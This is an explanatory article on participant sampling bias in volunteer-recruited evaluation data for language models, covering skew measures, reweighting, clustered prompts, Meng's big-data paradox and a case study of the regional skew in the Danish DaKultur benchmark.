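# Participant sampling bias in volunteer-recruited evaluation data for language models

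## What it means for evaluation prompts to cover a population

Researchers test a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, by giving it prompts (questions or instructions) and scoring its answers. Some test sets reuse school exams or are generated by software, but many consist of prompts that people wrote for the test or typed while using a chatbot. Researchers find these people through channels such as university notices, social media advertisements and public websites. Readers tend to apply the resulting score to a much larger group, such as Danish speakers or everyone who uses a chatbot. Participant sampling bias is the error that arises when the people who supplied the data differ from that larger group in ways that affect the score.

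Participants can serve as prompt writers, who compose the input, or as judges, who rate the model's answers. *Social Bias in Popular Question-Answering Benchmarks* (Kraft, Simon and Schimmler, 2025) describes how the division of these roles varies across benchmarks, the public test sets on which developers compare their models. Paid online workers wrote the more than 100,000 questions in SQuAD, a reading test about Wikipedia articles. The questions in NaturalQuestions came from Google searches, and workers supplied only the answers. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, software produced the items and people rated them. On an arena website, each visitor fills both roles by writing a prompt, comparing the answers of two unnamed models and voting.

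In volunteer recruitment, people decide to take part after seeing a notice, advertisement or website, and they may or may not be paid. Self-selection is the process by which the people who choose to take part come to differ from those who do not. This can happen without any mistake by the researcher. For example, a poster about testing an AI system will mostly attract people who walk past it, have an hour to spare and find AI interesting.

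### From recruitment to score

Recruitment determines who takes part in an evaluation, which affects the content of the prompts and how judges rate the answers. The score depends on both. Self-selection bias can shrink or disappear at any of these steps, so an unrepresentative group of participants is a reason to check the score but does not by itself justify discarding it.

*How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that younger users concentrated on education and programming, while older users focused more on finance, content creation and religion. No difference in topic between men and women remained significant after statistical correction. If the same holds elsewhere, a dataset with too many men could still have roughly the right mix of topics, but one with too many students probably would not.

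Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 and asked those who used chatbots at least weekly what they used them for. People with a degree had 1.86 times the odds of using them for practical tasks such as drafting text or looking up facts, but education made no detectable difference to whether people sought personal and emotional support. Men's odds of seeking such support were about a third lower than women's. Each extra decade of age lowered the odds of every kind of use by between 16 and 26 percent. A test set written mainly by male graduates would therefore probably contain too few requests for help with a relationship or a hard decision.

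Enock and Margetts report how well age, gender, education and political leaning together predict each of five kinds of use. The values run from 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale where 0 means no improvement over ignoring all four traits. Two people of the same age, gender and education can still want very different things from a chatbot.

Earlier research looked at whose judgements the labels reflect. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) had 1,096 volunteers from 87 countries rejudge 600 short texts from two existing datasets, one on socially acceptable behaviour and one on hate speech. The original labels agreed best with the judgements of Western, White, college-educated and younger people. On social acceptability, the correlation with the original labels was 0.76 for volunteers who had lived longest in English-speaking countries and 0.54 for those from the group of countries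 that the study classes as African-Islamic. Some of that gap may be noise, because the first group supplied 8,289 ratings of 300 texts and the second only 316, about one per text, which makes its average ratings less reliable. The volunteers had also selected themselves, as Santy and colleagues acknowledge, by coming to a website that offered to show them how their answers compared with other people's.

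How much a skewed sample of prompts and ratings changes a model's score depends on the model. If judges approve 80 percent of its answers on both programming and finance, the score is 80 percent whatever the mix of the two. Skew affects rankings less than scores, because a skew that lowers every model's score by three points leaves the order unchanged. The order changes only when the over-represented prompts or judges raise one model's score relative to another's.

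### Residents, users and prompts

Participants can be unrepresentative only relative to a target population. This is the group of people an evaluation should represent, such as a country's residents, a language's speakers, or chatbot users. Demographic skew is a group's share of the participants minus its share of the target population, in percentage points. If women make up 30 percent of the participants and 50 percent of the target population, the skew for women is minus 20 points.

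Coverage is a separate question of whether every group in the target population, and what it would ask, appears in the data at all. A researcher can give extra weight to the few prompts that pensioners wrote, but weighting can't add the prompts that other pensioners would have written if they had taken part.

A census counts residents, so it gives the right benchmark population for, for example, a health service that wants to offer a chatbot to every patient, but not for a company that wants to know how well a chatbot serves its current users, who are not a cross-section of residents. For British data on users, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) wrote to a random sample of addresses between November 2025 and March 2026, offered both paper and online questionnaires, and obtained 30,698 usable responses from people aged 16 or over. Of these respondents, 59 percent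 had used generative AI in the previous three months. The table compares that average with the rate in particular groups. Its last column divides each group's rate by 59 percent, which gives the group's share of users as a multiple of its share of residents.

| Group | Used generative AI in the last three months | Share of users relative to share of residents |
|---|---|---|
| Degree or higher | 75% | 1.27 |
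| Other qualification | 48% | 0.81 |
| No qualifications | 19% | 0.32 |
| London | 69% | 1.17 |
| North East England | 51% | 0.86 |
| Aged 75 to 84 | 18% | 0.31 |
| Aged 85 or over | 8% | 0.14 |

A dataset that included people without qualifications in their census proportion would contain about three times as many of them as the population of users does. Conversely, a dataset full of young graduates would match actual users better than it matched the census. These figures may not describe language model users exactly, because DSIT's definition of generative AI includes image tools and some workplace systems, although text tools alone reached 56 percent. Self-selection may also have affected the results, since only about 21 percent of the adults at the sampled addresses responded, but people did not already have to be online to be invited.

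Enock and Margetts recruited their survey respondents through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and matched the sample to the British population on age, gender and region. By the usual standards of online research, that makes the sample nationally representative. Yet 92.7 percent of respondents had used a language model, against 58 percent in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that Enock and Margetts cite. Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), from the British communications regulator, puts current use of AI tools at 54 percent of adults. Compared with the Ipsos figure, the Prolific sample is skewed by about 35 points towards people who have tried the technology. The survey had no quota (a target number of participants for a group, fixed in advance) for that trait. Enock and Margetts say that their overall rates of use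 are unlikely to represent the country, and offer the survey as evidence on what users do.

Even in that narrower comparison, the surveys only partly agree. In both, about three quarters of users report using the tools at least weekly. But 31 percent of Enock and Margetts's regular users turn to them for personal and emotional support at least occasionally, while only 10 percent of DSIT's online users had used AI for emotional or relationship issues in the last three months. Enock and Margetts's question also covers help with important decisions, and their figure excludes occasional users. It is hard to say how much of the gap comes from wording and how much from the people on Prolific.

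Chatbot logs cannot cover a whole population because they contain no questions from non-users. Of the non-users DSIT asked online, 44 percent preferred to do things without AI and 32 percent felt they did not know enough to use it. To cover all residents, evaluators have to find such people and ask what they would want from the system, and even then they collect prompts that these people would not have written unasked.

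Once the population is defined as users, evaluators still have to choose whether to sample people or prompts. Heavy users write more prompts, so they make up a larger share of a prompt sample than of a sample of people. Gizmodo reported that in OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, which excluded users under 18, users aged 18 to 25 sent 46 percent of the messages.

The gap is wider in WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), its makers collected them between April 2023 and May 2024 from visitors to a website who agreed to share what they typed. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) examined more than 500,000 of the English conversations and found that 34 percent involved generating fiction. But 2 percent of the users who generated fiction produced over 80 percent of those conversations.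 One WildChat user revised a single story across more than 30 similar conversations. When Gupta and colleagues counted only one conversation per user, fiction's share fell to 7.1 percent.

Both figures are correct. An evaluator should count prompts to measure the quality of the system's average answer, which puts Meredith Lexington in the sample 30 times, and count people to measure how many the system serves well, which puts her in it once. Problems arise when an evaluator draws prompts at random from a log and then describes the result as what users want.

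Some prompts in such logs hardly come from people. A later release of WildChat, with 4.8 million conversations, has enormous spikes in daily traffic, which *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) traces to large numbers of prompts that share an identical template, for tasks such as translation. The researchers kept only conversations from before September 2024. They also cannot count people exactly, because WildChat identifies users by scrambled internet addresses, and people can share an address or have more than one.

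### What benchmark papers record

Checking any of this requires two pieces of information: which population the evaluation is for, and who took part. Published papers often lack both.

*Missing the Margins* (Sen, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 211 papers on whether language models represent demographic groups, for example by imitating survey respondents or by giving different people equally good advice. Such a result needs a target population just as much as a result about who writes prompts does, yet 36 percent of the papers defined none. These papers most often concluded that models are representative: 45 percent did, compared with 22 percent of those explicitly about the United States and 11 percent of those about the whole world. Part of the explanation may be that many of the papers without a defined population test methods for removing bias, and the review counted a method that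 worked as a positive conclusion.

Benchmark papers report even less about who took part. Kraft and colleagues reviewed the papers behind 30 popular question-answering and reading benchmarks. Human annotators, meaning both writers and judges, worked on 29 of the benchmarks, and 17 of those 29 papers give no demographic information about them. None of the papers gives annotators' age, gender or ethnicity. Where a paper names a country or region, it is always the United States, Canada or North America in general. Half of the 30 papers state no criteria for choosing annotators.

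The contents of these benchmarks are skewed in recognisable ways. In CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, Kraft and colleagues found 179 questions with words such as "he" or "man" and 49 with words such as "she" or "woman". In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the United States accounts for 56 percent of the locations they retrieved. Some of the skew comes from the source material rather than the people who wrote the items, since BoolQ's questions came from Google searches and other benchmarks reproduce Wikipedia's biases. Kraft and colleagues could not test statistically whether the annotators' backgrounds contributed, because too few of the papers describe their annotators.

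## Measuring a skew and its effect on a score

When a dataset records who took part, evaluators can compare the participants with the target population and work out how far the difference could have moved a score. In an invented example, half of a benchmark's target population is under 50 and half is older. The benchmark's makers recruit 90 volunteers under 50 and 10 older ones. Each volunteer writes one prompt and judges the answers of two models, A and B. A model's score is its acceptance rate, the share of its answers that the judges approve. For now, we ignore chance and assume that the volunteers in each age group approve exactly as often as everyone else in that group would.

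| Group | Share of population | Share of sample | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| 50 and over | 50% | 10% | 50% | 64% |
| Average in the sample | | | 77% | 69.4% |
| Average in the population | | | 65% | 67% |

Model A leads by 7.6 points among the volunteers, but model B leads by 2 points in the population.

### Comparing the participants with the population

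The simplest measure is the demographic skew, which here is plus 40 points for people under 50 and minus 40 for older people. Another is the representation ratio, a group's share of the participants divided by its share of the population, which is 1.8 for the younger group and 0.2 for the older one. For a small group, the skew can be small even when the ratio is far from 1. If a group makes up 2 percent of the population and 1 percent of the sample, the skew is only 1 point, but the ratio is 0.5, so half the expected people are missing.

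Medical researchers often divide a group's share of participants by its share of the population. Neiberg, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Are older adult research participants representative of the general population?*, compared 3,671 participants in 19 studies at one American medical school with census figures for the surrounding area. They count a ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 as proportional. Most participants had heard about the studies through postcards, newspaper advertisements and similar notices. People aged 75 and over had a ratio of 0.6 (18 percent of participants against 29 percent of older residents), and college-educated people had a ratio of 3.3 (80 percent against 24).

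Some of that last figure may come from inconsistent definitions, because the paper describes the group as having "at least some college education" in one place and as college-educated in others. This problem is common with education data. In *Can we assess representativeness of cross-national surveys using the education variable?*, Ortmanns and Schneider (2016) compared the education levels in six European and international surveys with those in the EU's Labour Force Survey. They found many large differences and concluded that inconsistent measurement could explain most of them. An evaluator who finds too many graduates should therefore check that both sources define "graduate" the same way.

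Researchers summarize the skew across all groups with the dissimilarity index, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in shares. They halve the sum because every surplus in one group is a shortage somewhere else. In the invented benchmark, the two differences are 40 points each, so the index is 40 points, or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The index has long been used to measure residential segregation. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Housing Patterns* defines it as the percentage of a group that would have to move for every neighbourhood to have the same mix. In a sample, it is the percentage of participants whom the researchers would have to replace to remove the skew, so replacing 40 of the younger volunteers with older ones would balance the benchmark.

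The index depends heavily on how finely researchers divide the population. Hadfield and Konya (*The Global Representativeness Index*, 2026) applied it to Global Dialogues, a survey of attitudes to AI with about 1,000 participants per round from 50 to 70 countries. Averaged over seven rounds, the index was 0.01 for gender and 0.17 for continent, but 0.66 for combinations of country, gender and age. The United Nations data contain 2,699 such combinations, far more than the number of participants, so even the best possible sample of 1,000 would score about 0.21. An index of 0.2 could therefore mean that a sample is badly skewed on gender, or that it is close to the best possible for its size on all three traits together.

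Even a random sample rarely matches the population exactly. The standard error of a group's share measures how much that share typically varies from one random sample to the next. It is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the group's share of the population and *n* is the number of participants. For a group that makes up half the population, the standard error in a sample of 100 is 5 points, and about 95 percent of random samples fall within 1.96 standard errors, or 9.8 points, of 50 percent. Chance can therefore adequately explain a sample with 57 women out of 100, but not one with 570 out of 1,000, where the standard error is only 1.6 points. The 40-point skew in the invented benchmark is eight standard errors.

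For traits with several categories, researchers can use a chi-square test, as *A novel approach to assessing disparity in representativeness of clinical trial participants* does for trial participants at an American health system. For each group, they square the difference between the observed and expected numbers and divide the result by the expected number. They then add up the values for all groups. The total for the invented benchmark is 64, while a random draw would rarely give a total above 3.84.

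These tests check for bias in the recruitment method. If 57 of 100 participants are women, that is not good evidence that the method favours women, and a second round might well bring in too many men. But the 57 women affect this round's score just as much as they would if the method had favoured them.

Chance also affects the scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the same formula to acceptance rates, with the model's score in place of *p*. For model B's 64 percent among the ten older volunteers, the standard error is 15 points, so the range is 34 to 94 percent. Even that range is too narrow, because the formula relies on an approximation that works badly in small samples. If all ten had approved, the formula would give a standard error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such error bars for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data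 points.

### From a skew to an error in the score

Write *pᵢ* for a group's share of the sample, *qᵢ* for its share of the population, and *mᵢ* for the model's score in that group. The score in the sample is the sum of *pᵢ* × *mᵢ* over all groups, and the score in the population is the sum of *qᵢ* × *mᵢ*. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

error = Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*) × *mᵢ*

Because the differences in shares add up to zero, the error depends on the gaps between the groups' scores, not their overall level. With two groups, the error is the skew times the gap. A 7-point skew with a 10-point gap moves the average by 0.07 × 10 = 0.7 points, which few readers of a benchmark would care about. In the invented benchmark, the skew is 40 points and model A's gap is 30 points, so its score rises by 12 points. Model B's gap is 6 points, so the same volunteers raise its score by only 2.4 points.

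With more than two groups, the error can't exceed the dissimilarity index times the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups. This bound is useful when the group scores are uncertain. If the index is 0.2 and an evaluator is confident that no two groups differ by more than 10 points, the error is at most 2 points.

Whether a skew can change a ranking depends on each group's preference between the models. Model A is 10 points better among people under 50 and 14 points worse among older people, so it ranks first whenever the younger group makes up more than 14/24 of the sample, or 58.3 percent. A skew of 8.4 points is enough to put the wrong model on top. If model A had been better in both groups, no skew toward either group could have changed the ranking.

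*Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) reweighted the results of 15 models on MMLU, a test that covers 57 subjects, in three ways: giving every subject equal weight, weighting subjects by their number of questions, and doubling the weight of 23 quantitative and scientific subjects. The scores changed but the ranking did not. The best model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, led the runner-up by 9.8 to 10.7 points across the three versions. This suggests that modest changes in subject mix don't alter the ranking, at least when the leading models are far apart. It is weaker evidence about changes in who participates, because people differ in how they judge an answer as well as in what they ask.

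*Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports contrary evidence. It sorted users' votes between models by prompt topic and found that the ranking in some categories differed sharply from the overall one. Many models did about equally well on every topic, but a few did much better on isolated topics, including one that won 138 comparisons and lost 30 on its strong topic. If volunteers wrote unusually many prompts on that topic, the model would rise in the overall ranking.

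A changing mix of participants can also hide progress. Suppose the makers of the invented benchmark repeat it a year later with 60 younger and 40 older volunteers, and an updated model A scores 82 percent in the younger group and 54 percent in the older. It has improved in both groups, but its overall score has fallen from 77 to 70.8 percent. A method that Kitagawa published in 1955 separates the two causes of this change. Multiplying each group's change in share by its average score over the two years, then adding the results, gives the effect of the new mix, which is minus 8.7 points. Multiplying each group's change in score by its average share and adding again gives the effect of the model's improvement, which is plus 2.5 points. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) uses the same method to separate growth in AI-written text from changes in which kinds of web page exist.

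### What reweighting repairs and what it costs

Post-stratification means reweighting the results after collection so that each group counts in proportion to its share of the population. Each participant's weight is *qᵢ*/*pᵢ*, which in the invented benchmark is 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, for younger volunteers and 0.5/0.1, or 5, for older ones. The weighted scores are 65 for model A and 67 for model B, which restores the right order.

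Weighting makes the result less precise, since ten people now determine half of it. Hadfield and Konya calculate the loss of precision with a standard formula from survey statistics, the sum of *qᵢ*²/*pᵢ* over all groups. Here the sum is 0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1 = 2.78. Dividing the 100 volunteers by 2.78 gives an effective sample size of 36, so the weighted result is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 36 people. The calculation assumes that opinions vary about equally within each group.

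Most of that loss comes from the group that is too small. As Hadfield and Konya point out, over-representing a group wastes data, but under-representing one gives a few people's answers a large weight. If only five of the 100 volunteers had been older, the effective sample size would have been 19, while the dissimilarity index would have risen only slightly, from 0.40 to 0.45.

So weighting puts the two models in the right order on average, but not reliably in any one sample. Miller recommends comparing models prompt by prompt, because both tend to do badly on the same hard prompts and this shared variation cancels out. If the two models' results correlate at 0.5, a value Miller uses in a worked example, the weighted difference between their scores has a standard error of about 8 points, four times model B's true lead. Roughly four samples in ten would still put model A first. To reduce the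 standard error to 1 point, the researchers would need about 6,500 volunteers in the same 90-to-10 mix, or about 2,100 if half of them were older.

Weights can adjust judges as well as prompt writers. *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR* (2025) duplicates people's labels according to post-stratification weights, so that the pool of annotators matches the population. In the invented benchmark, that would mean copying each older volunteer's judgements until the older and younger groups had 90 each. Calculating error bars from all 180 judgements would badly overstate the precision, because the older half would still come from ten people. Weights can also go inside the statistical model that ranks systems, as in HUMAINE, which compares language models using census weights.

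### Where reweighting fails

If a group is missing from the sample, weighting cannot correct for it, and an evaluator can only calculate the lowest and highest possible scores. Suppose the missing group makes up 15 percent of the population and a model scores 60 percent among the rest. The rest contribute 0.85 × 60 = 51 points to the true score. The missing group adds nothing if it would reject every answer, and 15 points if it would approve every one. The true score therefore lies between 51 and 66 percent, however many people took part.

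Assumptions can narrow that range. If the absent group's score is within 20 points of everyone else's, the true score lies between 57 and 63. The 20-point limit can't be justified from the data, so it has to be defended on other grounds. The absent group could also change rankings. Without any assumption about the absent 15 percent, one model is certain to stay ahead of another only if it leads by more than 17.6 points among the participants.

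The range becomes very wide for chatbot logs. Recent non-users made up 41 percent of DSIT's survey. If the same share of residents is absent from the logs, a score of 60 percent among users would allow anything from 35 to 76 percent for all residents.

Volunteers may also differ from other people of the same age and gender, which is harder to detect. Suppose that the ten older volunteers are keen chatbot users who approve 64 percent of model B's answers, while older people in general would approve only 55 percent. Model A scores 50 percent with both groups. Model B's true average is 62.5 percent, below model A's 65, but reweighting the sample by age still gives model B 67. The unweighted sample happened to rank the models correctly, and reweighting reversed the order.

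Weighting removes only the error that comes from the mix of groups. It leaves any difference between participants and non-participants within a group, and raising the group's weight increases that difference's effect on the score. Age and gender weights, for example, would not have reduced the surplus of chatbot users among Enock and Margetts's respondents. Researchers could also weight on chatbot use, but only if they asked participants about it and have a reliable figure for chatbot use in the population.

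### Many prompts from few people

The standard error formula also assumes that data points are independent, but prompts and ratings from the same person usually aren't. Someone who asks for help with Python on Monday may well ask for it again on Tuesday, and a strict judge will rate strictly each time. Statisticians call a group of related data points like these a cluster.

Suppose now that each of the 100 volunteers writes ten prompts. The amount of information in the 1,000 prompts depends on *r*, the correlation between results from the same person. With *k* prompts per person, the effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*. Here, the effective sample size is 1,000 if *r* is 0, 357 if *r* is 0.2, and 100 if *r* is 1, because each person's additional prompts then add no information.

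The effective sample size falls much further when a few people write a large share of the prompts. If five volunteers wrote 100 prompts each and the other 95 wrote the remaining 500 between them, the effective sample size at the same *r* would be 88. WildChat's fiction conversations are more concentrated among a few users than the prompts in this example.

Miller measured the effect on existing benchmarks in which several questions share a source. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, and allowing for clustering by passage gave 1.34, about three times as much. On RACE-H, another reading test, the increase was only 10 percent. The same calculation works when the clusters are people, and it needs only an identifier that links each prompt to its writer. Researchers still largely report scores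 without any error bar, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for these calculations.

Adding up prompts per person corrects a result's error bars but doesn't remove the skew. If the five prolific writers all want help with Python, the benchmark will still mostly measure help with Python.

### Why a large volunteer sample can still be wrong

A popular website can collect prompts and votes from far more people than a survey institute could recruit. *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) gives an exact formula for how far the larger sample makes up for self-selection.

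Imagine giving everyone in the population two numbers. *R* is 1 for people who took part and 0 for everyone else, and *G* is the result each person would give, such as 1 for approving a model's answer and 0 for rejecting it. The sample's average is the population average of *R* × *G* divided by the average of *R*, which is the fraction of the population that took part, *f*. Subtracting the population average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G*, divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation times two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of *R* is the square root of *f*(1 − *f*). This gives Meng's identity:

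error = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of *G* and is larger when people disagree more. Meng calls *ρ*, the correlation between taking part and the result, the data defect correlation. The identity follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample, random or not.

A very small correlation can produce a large error. If the invented benchmark's population is a city of one million, model A's 12-point error corresponds to a *ρ* of only 0.0025. Recruiting more volunteers in the same mix leaves the error at 12 points, which is typical of a simple random sample of 16 people. Without reweighting, the benchmark can therefore never measure model A more accurately than 16 random participants typically would. For model B, whose error is 2.4 points, the limit is about 384 participants, because a sample's quality depends on the question as well as on the people in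 it.

For the 2016 US presidential election, Meng used a large survey to estimate a *ρ* of about −0.005 between responding and supporting Donald Trump. With that correlation, answers from 1 percent of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be as accurate as answers from a random sample of about 400. In a random sample, *ρ* shrinks as the population grows. When people select themselves, *ρ* may not shrink, and the error then grows relative to that of a random sample of the same size. The usual error bars still narrow as the sample grows, so more data can make a wrong estimate look more certain.

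The COVID-19 vaccination campaign allowed a rare test of survey accuracy because health authorities were counting the people vaccinated. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three online surveys with official counts of American adults who had received a first dose.

| Survey | How it reached people | Responses | Error by mid-May 2021 |
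|---|---|---|---|
| Axios-Ipsos | Panel recruited by post from a list of addresses, with tablets for people without internet | About 1,000 per round | 4.2 points |
| Census Household Pulse | Texts and emails to sampled households | About 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Delphi-Facebook | Invitations in Facebook's news feed | About 250,000 per week | 17 points |

In April 2021, the Facebook survey's quarter of a million weekly responses were equivalent to fewer than ten from a random sample. Comparisons within the surveys were also inaccurate. In March, the Facebook survey's ranking of US states by vaccination rate correlated only weakly with the official ranking (0.31), although the correlation had risen to 0.78 by May. The large surveys also overstated how fast vaccination was rising.

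All three surveys weighted their results by age and gender. The Facebook survey did not weight by education, and people without a college degree remained under-represented by nearly 20 points. They were also less likely to be vaccinated, which explains part of the survey's error. But the Household Pulse did weight by education and race, and its estimate was still more than ten points too high in late May. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the Axios-Ipsos survey by age and gender alone. Its estimate became 2 points too high, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey. Most of the difference therefore arose before weighting, from how the surveys found people and who answered.

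*Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to the study, objects that a single number can't sum up whether a survey suits every purpose, and notes that Meng's framework leaves out sources of error other than biased sampling. Bradley and colleagues calculated *ρ* from the total error, which includes any effect of question wording, and the Axios-Ipsos question was worded differently from the other two. This makes it harder to attribute all 17 points to self-selection, but the Facebook estimate is still just as inaccurate.

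Results from other countries support the warning about size, but they don't show that small surveys are accurate. In India, *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* found an average error of 37 points in a survey with about 25,000 responses a week and 14 points in one with about 2,700. In Germany, *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 surveys and found a median error of 9.8 points.

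Evaluators of language models have no official count to check against, because nobody records what share of a country's residents would approve a chatbot's answers. They also cannot estimate *ρ* from the volunteers alone, because *R* is 1 for all of them. But they could give the same task to a small random sample of the population and compare the results. For model A in the invented benchmark, 100 randomly chosen residents would give a better estimate than a million volunteers with the original 90-to-10 mix, recruited from a larger city.

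## DaKultur: Danish prompts recruited through universities

Several standard Danish tests for language models are translations from English, so a model can score well on them with little knowledge of Denmark. To test cultural knowledge directly, *DaKultur* (Müller-Eberstein, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) asked Danish speakers to write questions about Danish culture and judge the models' answers.

The researchers built a public website and advertised it for two months, mainly at Danish higher education institutions. Visitors could state the region where they grew up, their age range and their gender, or skip any of these questions. They then typed a question or task, which three models answered in an order that changed each time. Visitors gave each answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and could then write another prompt.

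Five other Danish speakers later checked that each prompt depended on Danish culture and sorted the prompts by topic. About 94 percent of the prompts passed. The final dataset contains 1,038 judged answers from 63 people. Each prompt produced three answers, so there are only 346 prompts, or five to six per person on average.

All three models are versions of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Two had learned to follow Danish instructions only from automatically translated examples, one starting from the basic version of Llama 2 and the other from its chat version. The third, SnakModel, had the same kind of instruction training, but its developers had first trained it on Danish text. The judges approved 42.4 percent of SnakModel's answers, 15.0 percent of the chat-based model's and 13.9 percent of the basic model's. They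 usually rejected answers because the facts were wrong or incomplete, and almost never because the Danish was bad.

### What a campus notice selects for

Campus recruitment most directly affects the sample's level of education. According to Statistics Denmark's *18-45 åriges status på uddannelse* (2025), 53 percent of people aged 25 to 45 who went to school in Denmark had completed a higher education programme by 2024. About 3 percent were still studying and 5 percent had dropped out, which leaves about 39 percent who had never started. A campus notice reaches people in that last group only if they work there or hear about the study from someone else.

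Education also depends on where people grew up. Statistics Denmark sorted the same age group by the municipality where they went to school at 13. Of former pupils in Gentofte, a suburb north of Copenhagen, 74 percent had completed higher education, compared with 39 percent of those in Lolland, an island municipality in the south. If every graduate were equally likely to see a notice and respond, Gentofte would supply almost twice as many volunteers per former pupil as Lolland. Part of this difference comes from parents' education. Of people whose parents had a long higher education, 78 percent had completed higher education themselves, compared with 27 percent of those whose parents had left education after basic schooling.

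The kind of institution matters too. Graduates from Gentofte and similar places had mostly taken long programmes, while those from Lolland had more often taken medium-length ones. A notice at a university would therefore favour the wealthy suburbs more than a notice at a college that trains nurses and teachers.

Campus recruitment also limits the age range, since few people enter higher education long before 20 and most staff have retired by 70. DaKultur had no participants under 20 or over 70. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues interpret the spread of ages within that range as a sign that news of the study reached people outside the universities. They may be right, but university staff alone could supply participants in their thirties through sixties.

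Recruiting through universities should also produce slightly more women than men, because 61 percent of Danish women aged 25 to 45 have completed higher education, compared with 46 percent of men. The participants were 28 women, 28 men, three people who chose "other" and four who did not answer. With so few participants, an even split is compatible with a recruitment method that slightly favours women.

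Campus volunteers may also be unusually good at using chatbots. In *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) call recruitment on campuses a "campus bubble". They reviewed 45 user studies of tools that use language models to help people track and reflect on their emotions. Of the 35 studies that reported ages, 33 had participants aged between 18 and 40, and about half of those had no one over 25. One study worked with teenagers, and another worked with two people over 60.

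Liu and colleagues argue that students and university staff can work around a badly worded prompt or a false answer, so a tool that succeeds with them may fail with older people or manual workers. They present this as likely but do not measure it. They also count participants' ages but not where participants were recruited, and a sample aged 18 to 40 need not come from a university. Their review is good evidence that such studies leave out older people, but weaker evidence of how many studies recruited on campus.

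The argument about skill is consistent with DaKultur's test runs. People wrote to the models conversationally, for example by saying hello and asking whether the model could tell them about a subject, and the models often replied only that they could. The researchers reworded the instructions until people wrote complete, single requests. Someone who uses chatbots every day needs less of this help, so the campus volunteers may have got better answers than other Danes would have. But experienced users may also be stricter judges, which would lower the acceptance rate.

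The researchers can't check any of this against participants' education, the trait that campus recruitment affects most directly, because they did not ask about it. They kept the form short to avoid putting off casual visitors, and chose the three traits they thought most likely to affect cultural answers.

### Comparing the participants with Denmark

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report a "slight skew" by region. They put the Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, 7 percent above its expected share, and Mid Jutland, North Jutland and Southern Denmark between 4 and 12 percent below theirs. They do not name the population statistic these figures are based on.

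It was probably the number of current residents. Based on the official counts republished in City Population's *Denmark*, the Capital Region had 32.2 percent of the national population on 1 January 2025. The share of DaKultur's participants who had grown up there was 39.7 percent, which is 7.5 points higher. The same calculation gives shortfalls of 5 to 12 points for the other three regions, close to the published range.

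With about 60 respondents, the standard error for the Capital Region is 6 points, so chance could easily produce its 7-point excess. Mid Jutland's 12-point shortfall is a little over two standard errors, which is harder to attribute to chance.

However, these shares are percentages of all 63 participants, including four who gave no region and four who chose "other", for example because they grew up abroad. Including them lowers the share of every Danish region, which makes the surpluses look too small and the shortfalls too large. The table excludes these eight people, and its participant numbers are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

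| Region of upbringing | Participants | Share of the 55 | Share of residents, 2025 | Skew in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital Region | 25 | 45.5% | 32.2% | +13 |
| Zealand | 14 | 25.5% | 14.3% | +11 |
| Mid Jutland | 7 | 12.7% | 22.9% | −10 |
| Southern Denmark | 6 | 10.9% | 20.7% | −10 |
| North Jutland | 3 | 5.5% | 9.9% | −4 |

On this count the Capital Region's excess is 13 points, or about two standard errors, so it looks less like chance. Zealand, the region around and south of greater Copenhagen, is over-represented by almost as many points. It has the highest representation ratio of the five regions, at 1.8 against 1.4 for the Capital Region, but the paper's text does not mention its over-representation.

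Combined, the two eastern regions have 46 percent of Denmark's residents but supplied 71 percent of the participants who named a Danish region, a skew of 24 points, or more than three and a half standard errors. To remove it, the researchers would have had to replace about 13 of their 39 eastern participants with people from Jutland or Funen. Splitting the country in two after looking at the data makes the result seem somewhat stronger than it is, but a chi-square test on all five regions leads to the same conclusion. The test statistic is 13.9, and a random draw would exceed 13.3 only one time in a hundred.

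Differences in education do not explain this pattern well. According to Statistics Denmark, vocational training was the highest qualification of 36 percent of people aged 15 to 69 in Zealand in 2018, the largest share of any region, compared with 22 percent in the Capital Region. If education were the main influence on who took part, Zealand should have been underrepresented.

Distance is a better explanation. Four of the five researchers worked at the IT University of Copenhagen, and people who grew up in Zealand can study in the capital without moving far. News of the study may have spread mostly among the researchers' students, colleagues and friends. The fifth researcher worked at Aalborg University, which has its main campus in North Jutland, but only three participants grew up in that region.

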